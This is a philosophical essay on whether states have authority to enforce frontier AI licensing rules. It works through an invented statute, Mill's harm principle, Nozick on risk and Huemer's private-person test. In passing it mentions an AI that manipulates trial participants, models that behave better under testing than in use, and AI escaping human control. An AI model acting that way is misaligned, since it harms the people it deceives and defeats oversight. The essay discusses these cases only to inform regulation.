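# What Gives a State the Authority to Enforce AI Rules That Go Beyond Preventing Harm to Others

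## What political authority is and what an AI licence asks of it

Political authority is a moral power to impose duties on people by issuing rules, and a right to enforce those rules. States claim it over drivers, taxpayers and landlords, and some now claim it over the companies that build AI. A state can claim it through a frontier model licence, a rule that forbids training or releasing the most capable AI models without the government's prior permission. Such a rule applies to careful developers as well as reckless ones.

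Suppose a company plans to train a large model that translates engineering manuals and would hurt nobody. An official at the licensing agency orders the company not to start because it has no permit, and fines it when it starts anyway. If a rival firm had given the same order and collected the same money, most people would call it extortion. For the fine to be more than force, something must be true of the state that is not true of the rival. Perhaps the official is permitted to take the money, or perhaps the company had a duty to obey the order. Either could be true without the other.

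### Permission to coerce, power to impose duties, right to rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes at least three kinds of moral standing that philosophers have called "political authority". The weakest is permission to coerce, which is also what "legitimacy" means in its narrow sense. A state with this permission does no wrong when it issues and enforces orders, even if nobody has a duty to obey them.

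Boxing shows how the permission can exist without a duty to submit. The philosopher Jason Brennan points out in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense* that each boxer has waived the right not to be punched, so each may punch the other. Neither has to stand still and be hit. Similarly, a state's officials could be permitted to seize the translation company's servers, while the company would do nothing wrong by moving the training run abroad before they arrived.

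A power to impose duties is a bigger thing to claim. People create and lift duties in small ways every day. Someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty to help, and someone who lends out a bicycle gives the borrower permission to use it. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour imposes a duty on a whole population, if it has the power to do so. Licensing uses this power twice, first when the statute creates a duty not to train and again when the agency's permit lifts that duty for one applicant. If the agency has the power, a company that starts training without a permit acts wrongly even if no official ever finds out.

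This power can also exist alone. Brennan imagines a council whose rules everyone ought to obey but which may never use force on those who don't. The idea is coherent, though he thinks it may well be false. An AI counterpart would be a standards body whose release rules every laboratory has a duty to follow, but which may not fine those that ignore them.

Some philosophers defend only a duty not to interfere with enforcement, which is weaker than a duty to obey. On that view, the translation company would be morally free to start its training run, but not to lock the inspectors out or wipe the logs.

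The right to rule includes the permission and the power, but it also means that subjects owe the state their obedience. When a doctor takes charge at a road accident and tells a bystander to press on a wound, the bystander probably has a duty to do it, but owes that duty to the injured person. The doctor has no great grievance of her own if the bystander walks off. But if a state has a right to rule, a company that trains a model without a required permit wrongs the state, or the citizens for whom the state acts, even if the model hurts nobody. Some theorists, including A. John Simmons and Thomas Christiano, see this as a higher form of political community because rulers and subjects recognise each other as free and equal.

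The power matters to a manager deciding whether to comply, while the permission matters to an official deciding whether to collect the fine.

Michael Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Political Authority*, the best-known recent case against the authority of states, argues that even a fine ultimately relies on physical force. An unpaid fine leads to further orders, and these must end in something the offender cannot defy. Christopher Morris, who examines this argument in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Michael Huemer on the State’s Political Authority*, doubts that every law needs the backing of force. He describes a state with good laws whose well-informed, rational subjects comply without any sanctions, and he regards coercion as secondary to the power to create obligations. The disagreement matters less for an AI licence than it might seem. Many companies would apply for a permit without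 any threat, but because the translation company did not, the agency needs a permission to coerce it as well as a power to impose duties on it.

The literature often uses "legitimacy" more loosely than this. Huemer means by it a right to make certain sorts of laws and enforce them by coercion, as Tom Palmer reports in Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls tied the word to the justification of coercive power, Joseph Raz to authority that actually creates duties, and the sociologist Max Weber to what people believe about their rulers. A poll in which most voters trust the AI regulator is evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it doesn't show whether the regulator is entitled to fine anyone.

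### Five features of the authority that states claim

Huemer's book also lists five features that people normally take a state's authority to have: generality, particularity, content-independence, comprehensiveness and supremacy. These features describe the state as a whole, and a licensing agency gets them from the state.

Generality means that the authority covers citizens at large. An agency with general authority binds even developers who lobbied against the statute or have never heard of it. Voluntary safety commitments are not general, because they bind only the companies that make them.

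Particularity means that a state has authority over one population, roughly the people within its borders. A Canadian agency's orders bind developers in Canada, but a laboratory in Seoul has no duty to obey them, however good the agency's rules are. This limit is harder to apply to AI than to most products, since a developer can train a model in one country, host it in another and sell it to users everywhere. An agency that wants to bind a foreign developer has to say which of those connections gives it authority, and why.

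Comprehensiveness means that the state may regulate a very wide range of human activity. Even an agency with a narrow remit can depend on it. If a state's authority covered only physical safety, the state could set up an office to test dangerous models, but that office could not also collect money for research or police the political slant of chatbots.

A state with supremacy answers to no higher human authority. If its agency refuses a permit, neither the company's board nor an industry association can overrule the decision, and no private firm may set up an office to issue rival permits. Courts and legislators can overrule the agency, but they are parts of the same state.

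The remaining element, content-independence, causes most of the difficulty about AI licences. A content-independent duty is a duty to do what a rule requires because the right body issued it, whatever the rule's merits. States are not the only source of such duties. Kevin Vallier, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Problematic Political Authority of Property Rights*, observes that a landowner can give visitors more or less any order that her property rights allow, for any reason she likes. A firm that owns a data centre can likewise refuse to rent its chips to a developer for any reason it likes. But owners have this authority only over their own property, whereas the state claims it over nearly everything and nearly everyone.

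### What a content-independent duty amounts to

Consider two companies. One is about to release a model that would help its users make nerve agents. It already has a strong duty not to, with or without a statute, and the agency's order mostly repeats what morality requires. The translation company has no such duty beforehand. Suppose it can even show that the agency set its size threshold ten times too low. If the company still ought to have waited for a permit, the reason has to lie in who issued the rule, since the content of the rule gives it none. (An agency often cannot tell the two companies apart in advance, and that uncertainty may itself be a reason to make both of them wait.)

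C4SS's *Political Authority with a Good Sense of Huemer (Part 1 of 2)*, a review of the book, overstates this duty by describing it as a duty to obey any law, good or bad. Huemer (2025), in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, says only that authority is content-independent "to some degree", and allows that a government may sometimes go so far that people may disobey. Those who believe in authority must therefore accept that a developer has to obey some mistaken orders, but they need not accept that it has to obey a monstrous one.

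A duty can be real and still be outweighed. James Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, compares it to a promise to meet a friend for lunch, which creates a real duty but should be broken to fetch a sick child from school. Similarly, a laboratory might have a duty to wait for its permit and still be right to start early, because doctors need the model this week to contain an epidemic.

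Raz held the stronger view that an authoritative order replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, rather than adding one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager who assigns an employee a task. The employee should stop weighing whether another task would be more efficient, but may still refuse the task if it is dangerous or immoral. Applied to the permit, this would mean that the company may not treat its low opinion of the threshold as a reason to ignore it. Hall calls Raz's view a minority one. On the more common view, the company may consider its opinion but must weigh it against the duty.

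Philosophers also disagree about whether content-independence belongs in the definition of political authority. Klosko (2011), in *Are Political Obligations Content Independent?*, thinks the usual view is open to theoretical and practical criticism, while Adams defends a revised version of the idea in *In Defense of Content-Independence*. Hall loosens the requirement, arguing that a theory of authority need not cover every law so long as it can account for duties to do things that morality did not already require. His version is the most practical for judging AI rules because it allows that a state could have the authority to require the permit but not the levy.

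### Legal authority and moral authority

An agency has legal authority when a valid law permits what it does. The translation company can contest this in court by arguing that its model falls below the threshold, that the agency skipped a required step, or that the constitution forbids the whole scheme. If the company loses, the ruling settles the legal question, but it cannot settle whether the state had the moral right to make and enforce the rule.

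The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) distinguishes obligations in the law from obligations to the law. Every legal system contains the former, and a permit rule that uses the word "must" creates one. An obligation to the law would be a moral duty to do what the legal system requires, and it takes an argument to show that anyone has it. Brennan, for example, finds it deeply implausible that bystanders had a duty to let a police officer arrest an escaped slave under the Fugitive Slave Act, even though the officer had full legal authority.

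An act can also be unlawful but morally justified. An official with no statutory power over computers might unplug a server seconds before it would have shut down a hospital. A court might find that the official broke the law, but few people would say that the official did wrong.

Ruling successfully does not settle whether a state has a moral right to rule. A state has what philosophers call de facto authority if it keeps order and its subjects generally obey because many of them believe in its authority. This is a fact about behaviour and belief, and an AI agency could have it from its first day simply because companies are used to obeying regulators.

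Even a state with moral authority may not have it in all its parts and actions. According to Brennan, the question of authority arises separately for a type of regime, a particular government, an office within it, its procedures, a single law and a single decision. Showing that a democracy has authority in general does not show that its AI agency has any, still less that each section of the agency's statute does.

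### The example law

The invented statute below has several different kinds of sections, which makes this easier to see. An agency administers it and fines developers who break it.

1. *Testing provision.* Before releasing a model, a developer must test it for capabilities that could kill people or disable infrastructure.
2. *Permit provision.* A developer must obtain the agency's permission before any training run above a set size.
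3. *User-protection provision.* A developer must limit what consenting adults can do with a model at their own risk.
4. *Levy provision.* A developer must pay a contribution to public research.
5. *Government-access provision.* A developer must give the government early access to its models, and must serve domestic users before foreign ones.
6. *Content provision.* A developer must keep its models' outputs politically neutral.

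The translation company fell foul of the permit provision. It might have been happy to run the tests.

### The order of the questions

The first step is to ask what a single provision requires of a single developer, and what happens if the developer refuses. A lawyer can say whether the statute does require it. The moral inquiry then begins with harm. Mill's harm principle allows the use of power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. Some part of a provision may pass that test, and we call the rest the remainder.

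The next question is whether a private person could permissibly enforce the remainder by the same means. If so, the state needs no special authority to enforce it. If not, it makes sense to look for a source of authority, such as the developer's consent, delegation by people who already hold the right, fairness, duties to others, the quality of the state's decisions, or a democratic vote. People often start here, by asking whether the government is democratic, and then apply the answer to the levy and the content rule without further thought.

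A proposed source of authority needs to be checked against the specific provision. It may permit the state to coerce without creating a duty to obey, or the reverse, and it may apply only to developers who accepted the scheme. If it does create a duty, the last question is how strong the duty is. For the translation company, that means asking whether it had a good enough reason to start without its permit.

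## Separating the parts of a rule that prevent harm to others from the rest

Nearly every political philosophy, including those most hostile to the state, allows force against someone about to kill or rob another person. An AI rule that only prevents this kind of harm is much easier to defend than one that raises money or protects adults from themselves, so the inquiry begins with harm.

### Mill's principle and the sale of poisons

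The harm principle, which allows power over unwilling adults only to prevent harm to others, comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill writes that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for using such power. He meant the principle to limit both law and the pressure of public opinion, and he did not apply it to children. He also protected conduct that affects other people only with their free and undeceived consent, which includes much of what adults do with chatbots.

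The part of a rule that prevents harm to others may still be unjustified, because interfering may do more harm than it prevents. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warns that only damage to others, or a probability of it, can justify interference, but that it does not always do so.

Mill's fullest discussion of prevention, in the same chapter, concerns the sale of poisons. He says the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, so he looks for precautions that hinder the murderer and barely trouble anyone else. He accepts a warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. He also accepts a register in which the seller records the time, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate,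 because that would always make poison expensive to get for legitimate uses, and sometimes make it impossible.

These precautions have close counterparts in AI. A developer can publish its model's dangerous capabilities and keep a record of who rents the model and for what. The permit provision looks more like the doctor's certificate, because everyone with an innocent purpose must first get an official's approval. Mill's objection doesn't carry over unchanged, since an AI model might cause far more deaths than a bottle of arsenic could. But a licensing agency should still have to explain why disclosure and record-keeping would not be enough.

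Mill accepted some licences. He thought the state could allow only people of known good conduct to run pubs, and could withdraw a licence after repeated breaches of the peace. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs in order to make working people drink less. The same permit can prevent harm to others or serve another purpose, depending on why officials refuse it.

He also thought that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate activity can accurately be described as making some crime easier. For example, an AI model that writes good English makes fraud easier.

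Mill may offer developers less support than they hope. He regards selling to the public as a social act within society's jurisdiction, and he objects to restrictions on selling poison because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. He would probably have worried more about the liberty of the engineers who wanted the translation company's manuals than about the company's own.

### Two readings of the principle

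On the causation reading of Mill's harm principle, the state may interfere with conduct only if that conduct causes harm to others. On the wider prevention reading, it may also interfere with harmless conduct if doing so prevents harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a recent paper on this dispute, traces the causation reading to D. G. Brown in 1972 and the prevention reading to David Lyons in 1979.

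Mill's text gives some support to both readings. He says there is no room for interference when conduct affects nobody else, which suits the causation reading. But he also says the state may compel people to give evidence in court or to save a life, which suits the prevention reading, since a witness who stays at home did not commit the crime. Mill explains this by saying that people can cause evil by inaction. Many philosophers would dispute that claim, and the prevention reading does not depend on it.

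Before anyone could legislate with the causation reading, it would have to cover conduct that merely risks harm. It would also have to let the law forbid a type of act that tends to cause harm, even though some acts of that type are harmless, and specify how far back along a chain of causes the state may go. Mark Tunick argued in 2024 that Mill would stop at the proximate cause, roughly the last responsible person before the harm. On this view, if a terrorist used a model to make nerve agent, the terrorist would be the proximate cause, and the state would have little authority over the developer.

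*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* makes a good case against Tunick's version. In an 1868 letter, Mill called for stronger measures against receivers of stolen goods because without receivers there could be no professional thieves. He also thought that someone who instigates a killing may deserve punishment if the killing follows and is probably connected with what was said. Both views fit the prevention reading, but they also fit a broader causation reading that covers anyone in the sequence of events leading to the harm, including the developer of the nerve-agent model.

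The two readings differ on whether the state may require the translation company to get a licence. Under the causation reading, the state must show that the company's training run belongs to a type that tends to cause harm. The run is both a "large training run", which may be such a type, and a "training run on engineering manuals", which is not, and the principle doesn't settle which description an official should use. Under the prevention reading, the description doesn't matter. Suppose the agency can examine only ten runs a month and makes the company wait so that examiners can deal with a more worrying run. The prevention reading allows this because the delay helps prevent harm, even though the company contributes nothing to the danger.

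The prevention reading also lets the state burden people for dangers they did not create. The state could order a careful laboratory to lend its security engineers to a careless one, or tax a bakery to pay for model testing. Anyone who adopts this reading needs a separate limit on such burdens. Mill offers a starting point when he says that making people answer for evil they failed to prevent should be the exception.

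The causation reading is the better starting point for assessing a statute. It leaves more of the statute to be justified on other grounds, and the prevention reading will nearly always permit whatever the causation reading permits.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Suppose a developer goes ahead with a dangerous run and, by luck, nobody dies. The developer may not have harmed anyone, since nobody is worse off unless living under a danger is itself a loss. Mill doesn't have to settle whether it is, because he lets the state act on a probability of damage. The answer matters more for compensation. If the risk is a harm, the developer owes something to everyone it endangered, even though nothing went wrong.

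Robert Nozick, who thought that a state has only the rights that individuals transfer to it, wrote the best-known treatment of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks why people may not simply cross one another's boundaries and pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer is that some injuries cannot be compensated, and that someone who takes a risk may turn out to be unable to pay. He also appeals to fear. If you were told that a stranger might break your arm next month and would give you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 would fully cover the injury. Nobody compensates the people who were afraid but not injured, so the public has an interest in banning the practice. All three reasons apply to a training run that might kill a million people.

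Nozick is much less sure how small a risk has to be before people may impose it freely, and he admits that he knows of no satisfactory theory. One idea is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid whatever exceeds some limit. But a tradition that treats stealing a penny as a violation of rights counts even tiny harms, so it gives no basis for setting the limit. Small risks also add up. A hundred developers might each stay below any reasonable limit but together create a serious danger, and it is then unclear which of them the state may stop.

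An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hitting anyone, so Nozick thinks that people who forbid him to drive for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. In Nozick's view, they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who is forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process but has other profitable lines of work. The difference is that nearly everyone drives, so a person who can't is at a disadvantage compared with most people.

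By this standard, the translation company would probably get no compensation. Training a giant model is not a normal part of life, and the company can sell translations from a smaller one. A start-up with no other possible business has a better claim, since Nozick suggests that people who lose their only way to earn a living should perhaps be compensated.

Murray Rothbard, an economist who rejected the state altogether, objected that once force is permissible against risky activities "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026) sides with Rothbard in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, pointing out that Nozick's argument needs a right to forbid methods of private justice merely because they are not known to be safe. The objection has some force for AI, because no new frontier model is known to be safe and frightened voters could demand a ban on almost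 anything. Taken strictly, though, it would also prevent the state from stopping the man playing Russian roulette before the gun went off. It is more sensible to conclude that fear alone is a poor ground for a prohibition, and that the state should have to give evidence of how likely and how large the harm is.

### Paying the people at risk, or asking them

If people can sell permission to put them at risk, developers might buy it from them. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone they endanger in advance. Ordinary liability insurance pays out after the event, so it could not compensate anyone if everybody were dead. Aircraft owners could in principle also pay the people they fly over in advance. A developer's premium would rise with the danger, and a developer that could not afford it would have to stop. Soares regards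 imposing the risk without paying as a form of theft.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that a run has a 1% chance of killing a million people and that each life is valued at $10 million. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, or $100 billion. If the danger fell evenly on the world's eight billion people, each would receive $12.50 in compensation. If the translation company could prove that its run was safe, it would pay nothing and need no one's permission.

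Some people would take the $12.50, and others would refuse any sum. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave a person no worse off, from market compensation, which is the price the person would have held out for. Only bargaining can establish market compensation, and nobody can bargain with eight billion people. In practice an official would set the price, and those who refused it would bear the risk anyway. Soares calls the payment a trade, but for these people it would be closer to a compulsory purchase. He also lists other difficulties, including how to measure the risk and how to pay people who don't yet exist, and he does not expect anyone to set the scheme up. As a last resort he supports a worldwide halt enforced by states.

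The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts from whether the people exposed to a risk have consented to it. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model that might escape human control has asked almost none of the people it could kill.

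But individual consent is hard to apply on this scale. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, explains that giving everyone a veto would stop every project that affects many people. Anything less exposes some people to a risk they never accepted. Häggström concludes that developers need the public's collective consent, which raises questions about democratic authority rather than harm.

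Häggström's treatment of tolerable risk is more directly useful to a regulator. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI wipes out humanity, because AI might also save people from other disasters. Häggström, who puts the actual risk at 10% or more, points out that such a limit can't be applied to each release separately. At 2% each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. An agency that judged each release on its own could approve them all and still allow a total risk it would never have accepted. Preventing harm is therefore a reason to cap the total risk. But the harm principle doesn't determine who may release AI under the cap, and an agency that chose its favourites could not defend that choice as harm prevention.

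### A worked example: screening fifty training runs

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Developers plan 50 large training runs. Two of them each carry a 1% chance of killing a million people, and the other 48 are harmless, but nobody knows which are which. The expected number of deaths is

2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 20,000.

This is an average over very different outcomes. There is a 98% chance that nobody dies at all.

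Now suppose the agency screens every plan with a test that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly stops 20% of harmless ones. On average 0.2 dangerous runs get through, so expected deaths fall to

0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 2,000.

Because of the test, the agency also stops about ten harmless runs (0.2 × 48 = 9.6), which make up more than four in five of the runs it stops. In this example, the translation company's run is one of the harmless ones.

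On the prevention reading, the agency may stop the company because the screening as a whole saves 18,000 expected lives. On a strict causation reading, which looks at each run separately, the agency may not, since this run would have caused no harm. But nobody could apply the strict reading without knowing the future, so the causation reading is workable only if it judges types of run. Before the test, a run picked at random has a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing the disaster, which amounts to 400 expected deaths. That seems ample reason to require the test of everyone. Among runs that fail, about 16% are dangerous, and each carries nearly 1,600 expected deaths. Forbidding runs that fail is like forbidding people to drive at twice the speed limit, even though most who do so hit nobody.

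Both readings therefore permit this screening, but only because the danger is so large. If each of the two dangerous runs could kill ten people instead of a million, the screening would save 0.18 lives on average. The prevention reading would still formally permit it, but under the causation reading it would be hard to identify a type of act dangerous enough to forbid.

Neither reading determines whether the screening is worth the loss of the harmless runs it stops. It saves 18,000 expected lives but also stops 9.6 harmless runs, which works out to 1,875 lives saved per harmless run stopped. If each of those harmless runs would have produced a medical model that saved more than 1,875 lives, the screening would cause more deaths than it prevented. A ban on all 50 runs would save the last 2,000 expected lives but stop 38 more harmless runs, saving only about 52 lives for each additional harmless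 run stopped.

The example also shows that a good safety rule can include restrictions that prevent no harm to others. Suppose a second test, taking a week, would clear seven of the ten wrongly stopped runs and let no dangerous one through. If the agency doesn't use it, continuing to ban those seven runs prevents no harm. Refusing a run because the applicant is foreign, or because an established firm complained about the competition, also prevents no harm.

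### Whether liability could do the same work

Courts that make developers pay for the damage they cause leave harmless developers alone, which is an advantage over screening. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to developers, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer would then pay for the harm however careful it had been. Under the American negligence law he describes, a victim instead has to prove that the developer failed to take some reasonable precaution.

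The difficulty is that the harm can be far larger than a developer can pay for. At $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance would be bankrupt after paying 1% of that. If a dangerous run has a 1% chance of causing those deaths, the expected loss is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $1 billion. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful, and no payment could compensate the people killed.

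Weil's answer is to punish near misses. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The court would make the developer pay for their injuries and also for the much larger disaster the system might have caused. For this to work, near misses have to be much more common than disasters. With the figures above, there would have to be about 100 for each disaster, so that 100 payments of $100 billion add up to $10 trillion. Ten payments would cover only a tenth of the danger. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, the state may need to approve models in advance.

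Liability can therefore replace much of a licence, but probably not all of it. If a model gives faulty engineering advice or leaks customers' data, the developer can compensate the victims, and requiring a licence would restrict many people for little extra protection. Preventing harm is a strong reason to require a licence only where the damage would be too great for anyone to compensate. Compulsory insurance is an intermediate option. It would keep out developers that cannot cover their risks, but, as Nozick noticed, it also punishes uninsured people who hurt nobody.

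### Approval on the model of drug licensing

People who want AI licences often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this kind of approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may proceed, and the need for approval makes the firm test more thoroughly than it otherwise would.

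Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early and influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that fines come too late for the worst dangers and suggested requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly another to develop one. They wanted to start at development because thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. The United States already controls some dangerous research this way, requiring people who hold certain germs and toxins to register and submit to inspection. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that licences could be excessive for the models of 2023, and that only the highest-risk activities would ever warrant them.

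Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug approval is a good template for regulating AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can alter it after approval. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate its frequency from large trials. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a model may behave better under test than in use. Regulators can also see most drug development, while a small or foreign laboratory might train a model unnoticed. Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these problems as permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and regulators gained the power to block new drugs only in the 1930s.

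These practical objections affect the moral argument because they determine how much harm a permit prevents. Suppose the test in the worked example caught only 20% of dangerous runs and still stopped 20% of harmless ones. Expected deaths would fall by 4,000, but they would fall just as much if the agency banned ten runs at random. Few people would think that a developer wrongs anyone by ignoring a random ban. An agency with such a poor test would need some other source of authority for nearly all of its refusals.

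A former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission raises a different objection in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). In his experience of licensing the airwaves, licences came to protect the businesses that held them. He expects AI licences to shield the largest developers from competition while freely available models escape control, much as pirate radio stations do. He would prefer a specialist agency to set standards for everyone. His argument is weaker against a permit confined to catastrophic risks, because the smaller open models he describes were less capable than the ones that worried advocates of licensing. But it does identify something a licence would probably do besides preventing harm, which is to keep out competitors whose models are not dangerous.

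### Sorting the six provisions

A simple way to check whether a requirement in the example law prevents harm to others is to imagine removing it and ask whether anyone else would be in more danger. The table follows the causation reading except where noted.

| Provision | Part that prevents harm to others | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests for capabilities that could kill people or disable infrastructure | Tests whose results could not change any decision |
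| Permit | Screening for catastrophic risk; security against theft | Refusals and delays unconnected with danger |
| User-protection | Safeguards for bystanders and for users whom the developer deceives | Limits on informed, consenting adults |
| Levy | Charges for risks that the payer creates; on the prevention reading, also money for safety research | Money for other public research |
| Government-access | Early access for finding and fixing dangerous flaws | Serving domestic users first; access for commercial or political advantage |
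| Content | Bans on outputs that defraud or defame people | Political neutrality |

One clause that prevents harm to others does not make the whole statute harm prevention, though people often treat it that way. A minister might make this mistake by arguing that because the law stops AI from killing people, a developer who objects to the levy is reckless about safety. The developer's objection doesn't threaten safety, since the state could repeal the levy and keep every test. The reverse mistake is to dismiss the tests because the content provision is indefensible.

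### Self-harm, future people, lost jobs and national advantage

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for a plan for a forty-day fast. Mill argues that a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, others may only warn him. By the same reasoning, the state could require the chatbot to describe the risks of fasting, but a ban on the plan would go beyond preventing harm to others. Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. A developer that tells the user the fast is safe also cannot rely on the user's consent, because it has deceived the user.

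Mill found it harder to judge people who make a living from other people's weaknesses. He thought the state must tolerate gambling but declined to decide whether it may punish the keeper of a gambling house. A developer that tunes a chatbot to keep a gambler betting is in much the same position, and Mill's principle does not clearly settle the case.

If a developer lets a dangerous model leak and someone uses it decades later to kill a person born in 2040, that person suffers an ordinary harm despite the delay. But if humanity dies out, it is unclear whether the people who would have been born later are worse off for never existing. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths, or ten billion if one includes the 10,000 trillion future people in one estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He now thinks it is unnecessary to bring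 future people into the argument. The harm-preventing case for stopping a training run with that risk can rest on the people already alive.

The translation company was supposed to hurt nobody, yet human translators may lose work to its model. Mill says that competitors who suffer such losses have no right to protection unless their rivals used force, fraud or treachery. Tunick takes him to mean that these losses are not harms. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* offers what seems the better interpretation, that they are harms which society does well to leave alone because everyone gains from competition. The difference would matter if AI put millions out of work at once. On Tunick's view, a rule to protect their jobs would still fall entirely outside harm prevention, while on the other view the state could reconsider whether leaving the losses alone still served the general interest.

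Even so, the harm principle would be useless if every loss counted as a harm. Successful products cost rivals money, and controversial chatbot answers annoy people. If such losses justified force, the state could forbid anything, and no part of any rule would count as going beyond preventing harm.

Similarly, governments may describe falling behind another country in AI as a harm to their citizens, and sometimes it is. If a hostile state is preparing to attack hospital computers, early access to a model that can find flaws in those computers protects patients. But a rule that makes a developer serve domestic firms before foreign ones mostly shifts profits from one group to another, and the foreigners who have to wait also count as "others" who can be harmed.

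## What a state without special authority could enforce

If nothing made states morally special, officials would have only the rights that everyone else has. They could still stop an AI developer who was about to kill someone, because anyone may do that. Michael Huemer thinks that nothing does make states morally special. If he is right, a licensing agency may enforce only what a private person could enforce in its place.

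### The village vigilante

Huemer introduces the problem with a village that has vandals and no government. In IEET's summary of the case, you and your family go on armed patrol and keep the vandals you catch in your basement for a few years. Then you send your neighbours the bill, and those who won't pay join the vandals. Most people would condemn this. But governments also run police forces and prisons and make everyone pay for them, and most people approve. Huemer's explanation of the difference can be set out as an argument:

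1. A private person or organisation may coerce others only with a strong justification.
2. States enforce their laws by coercion, and the same standard applies to them unless something gives them special moral standing.
3. None of the proposed grounds, such as a social contract or a democratic vote, gives them that standing.
4. Therefore a state may coerce people only where a private person or organisation in its place could.

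Hardly anyone rejects the premise about private coercion, and Huemer keeps it modest by allowing that a good enough reason can justify coercion. He criticises libertarians such as Ayn Rand and Rothbard for theories that would forbid stealing a loaf of bread even to save someone from starving.

The premise that states answer to the same standard as private agents is also weaker than it looks. In *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 2*, Huemer says only that people who think the state is different must say what the difference is. He compares the state with any private agent, including organizations such as Exxon and the Catholic Church. A fair comparison for a government AI agency would therefore be a rich private safety institute with skilled testers, its own guards and no statutory authority.

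Most of the disagreement is about whether every proposed ground for state authority fails. Huemer rejects theories one by one, so his conclusion depends on how complete his list is. In *Natural Duties and Political Authority*, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Massimo Renzo points out that Huemer's book leaves out gratitude, duties that come from belonging to a society, and Raz's account of authority. If any one ground gave the state authority to enforce a particular provision, Huemer's argument would fail for that provision.

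A reader can accept the conclusion without wanting to abolish the state. Huemer is an anarchist because he also believes that competing private protection agencies would keep order better. In a Cato Unbound symposium on the book, he grants that if relying on such agencies proved disastrous, a minimal state would be justified, though that state would still have no authority.

### The private-person test

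Huemer's main example of justified coercion is a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail out the water. One passenger pleads with the others to bail, but they refuse, so he draws a gun and orders them to start. He seems entitled to do this, but not to make them pray to Poseidon or give $50 to his friend Sally.

The private-person test asks whether a private person could permissibly enforce a rule by the same means as the state. The imagined person has the state's evidence and equipment but no state to call for help. The lifeboat suggests five conditions:

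- *Serious threat:* people will suffer grave harm if nobody acts.
- *Good evidence:* the enforcer has solid grounds for believing in the threat.
- *Force likely to work:* the coercion would probably reduce the danger.
- *No milder means:* persuasion, warnings or a smaller use of force would not be enough.
- *Proportion:* the expected benefits are much larger than the expected harms.

For AI, much depends on how the test treats small probabilities. Huemer's book requires very large *expected* benefits. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *What's Missing in The Problem of Political Authority*, requires coercion to be "highly likely" to bring much better consequences. Both versions give the same answer in the lifeboat case, but they differ on a training run with a 1% chance of killing a million people. Stopping it saves 10,000 lives on average, which easily satisfies Huemer's version,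 but it fails Caplan's because in 99 cases out of 100 it saves nobody. Huemer's version is better, since Caplan's would also rule out stopping Nozick's man who plays Russian roulette on other people, because he will probably hurt nobody the first time he pulls the trigger.

### Which enforcement would pass

Suppose a developer refuses to test a model it is about to release, even though the previous model gave chemists some help with nerve agents. A public warning wouldn't be enough, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The private safety institute could permissibly block the release for the week that testing takes. For the same reason, a state without special authority could enforce most of the example law's testing provision. It could also require the translation company to test its model, if nobody could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model of that size without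 testing it.

A state without special authority could even be justified in fining those who refuse the tests. Private people don't normally fine each other, but threatening to take money is milder than sending guards into the server room. The fine could be no larger than needed to get the tests done.

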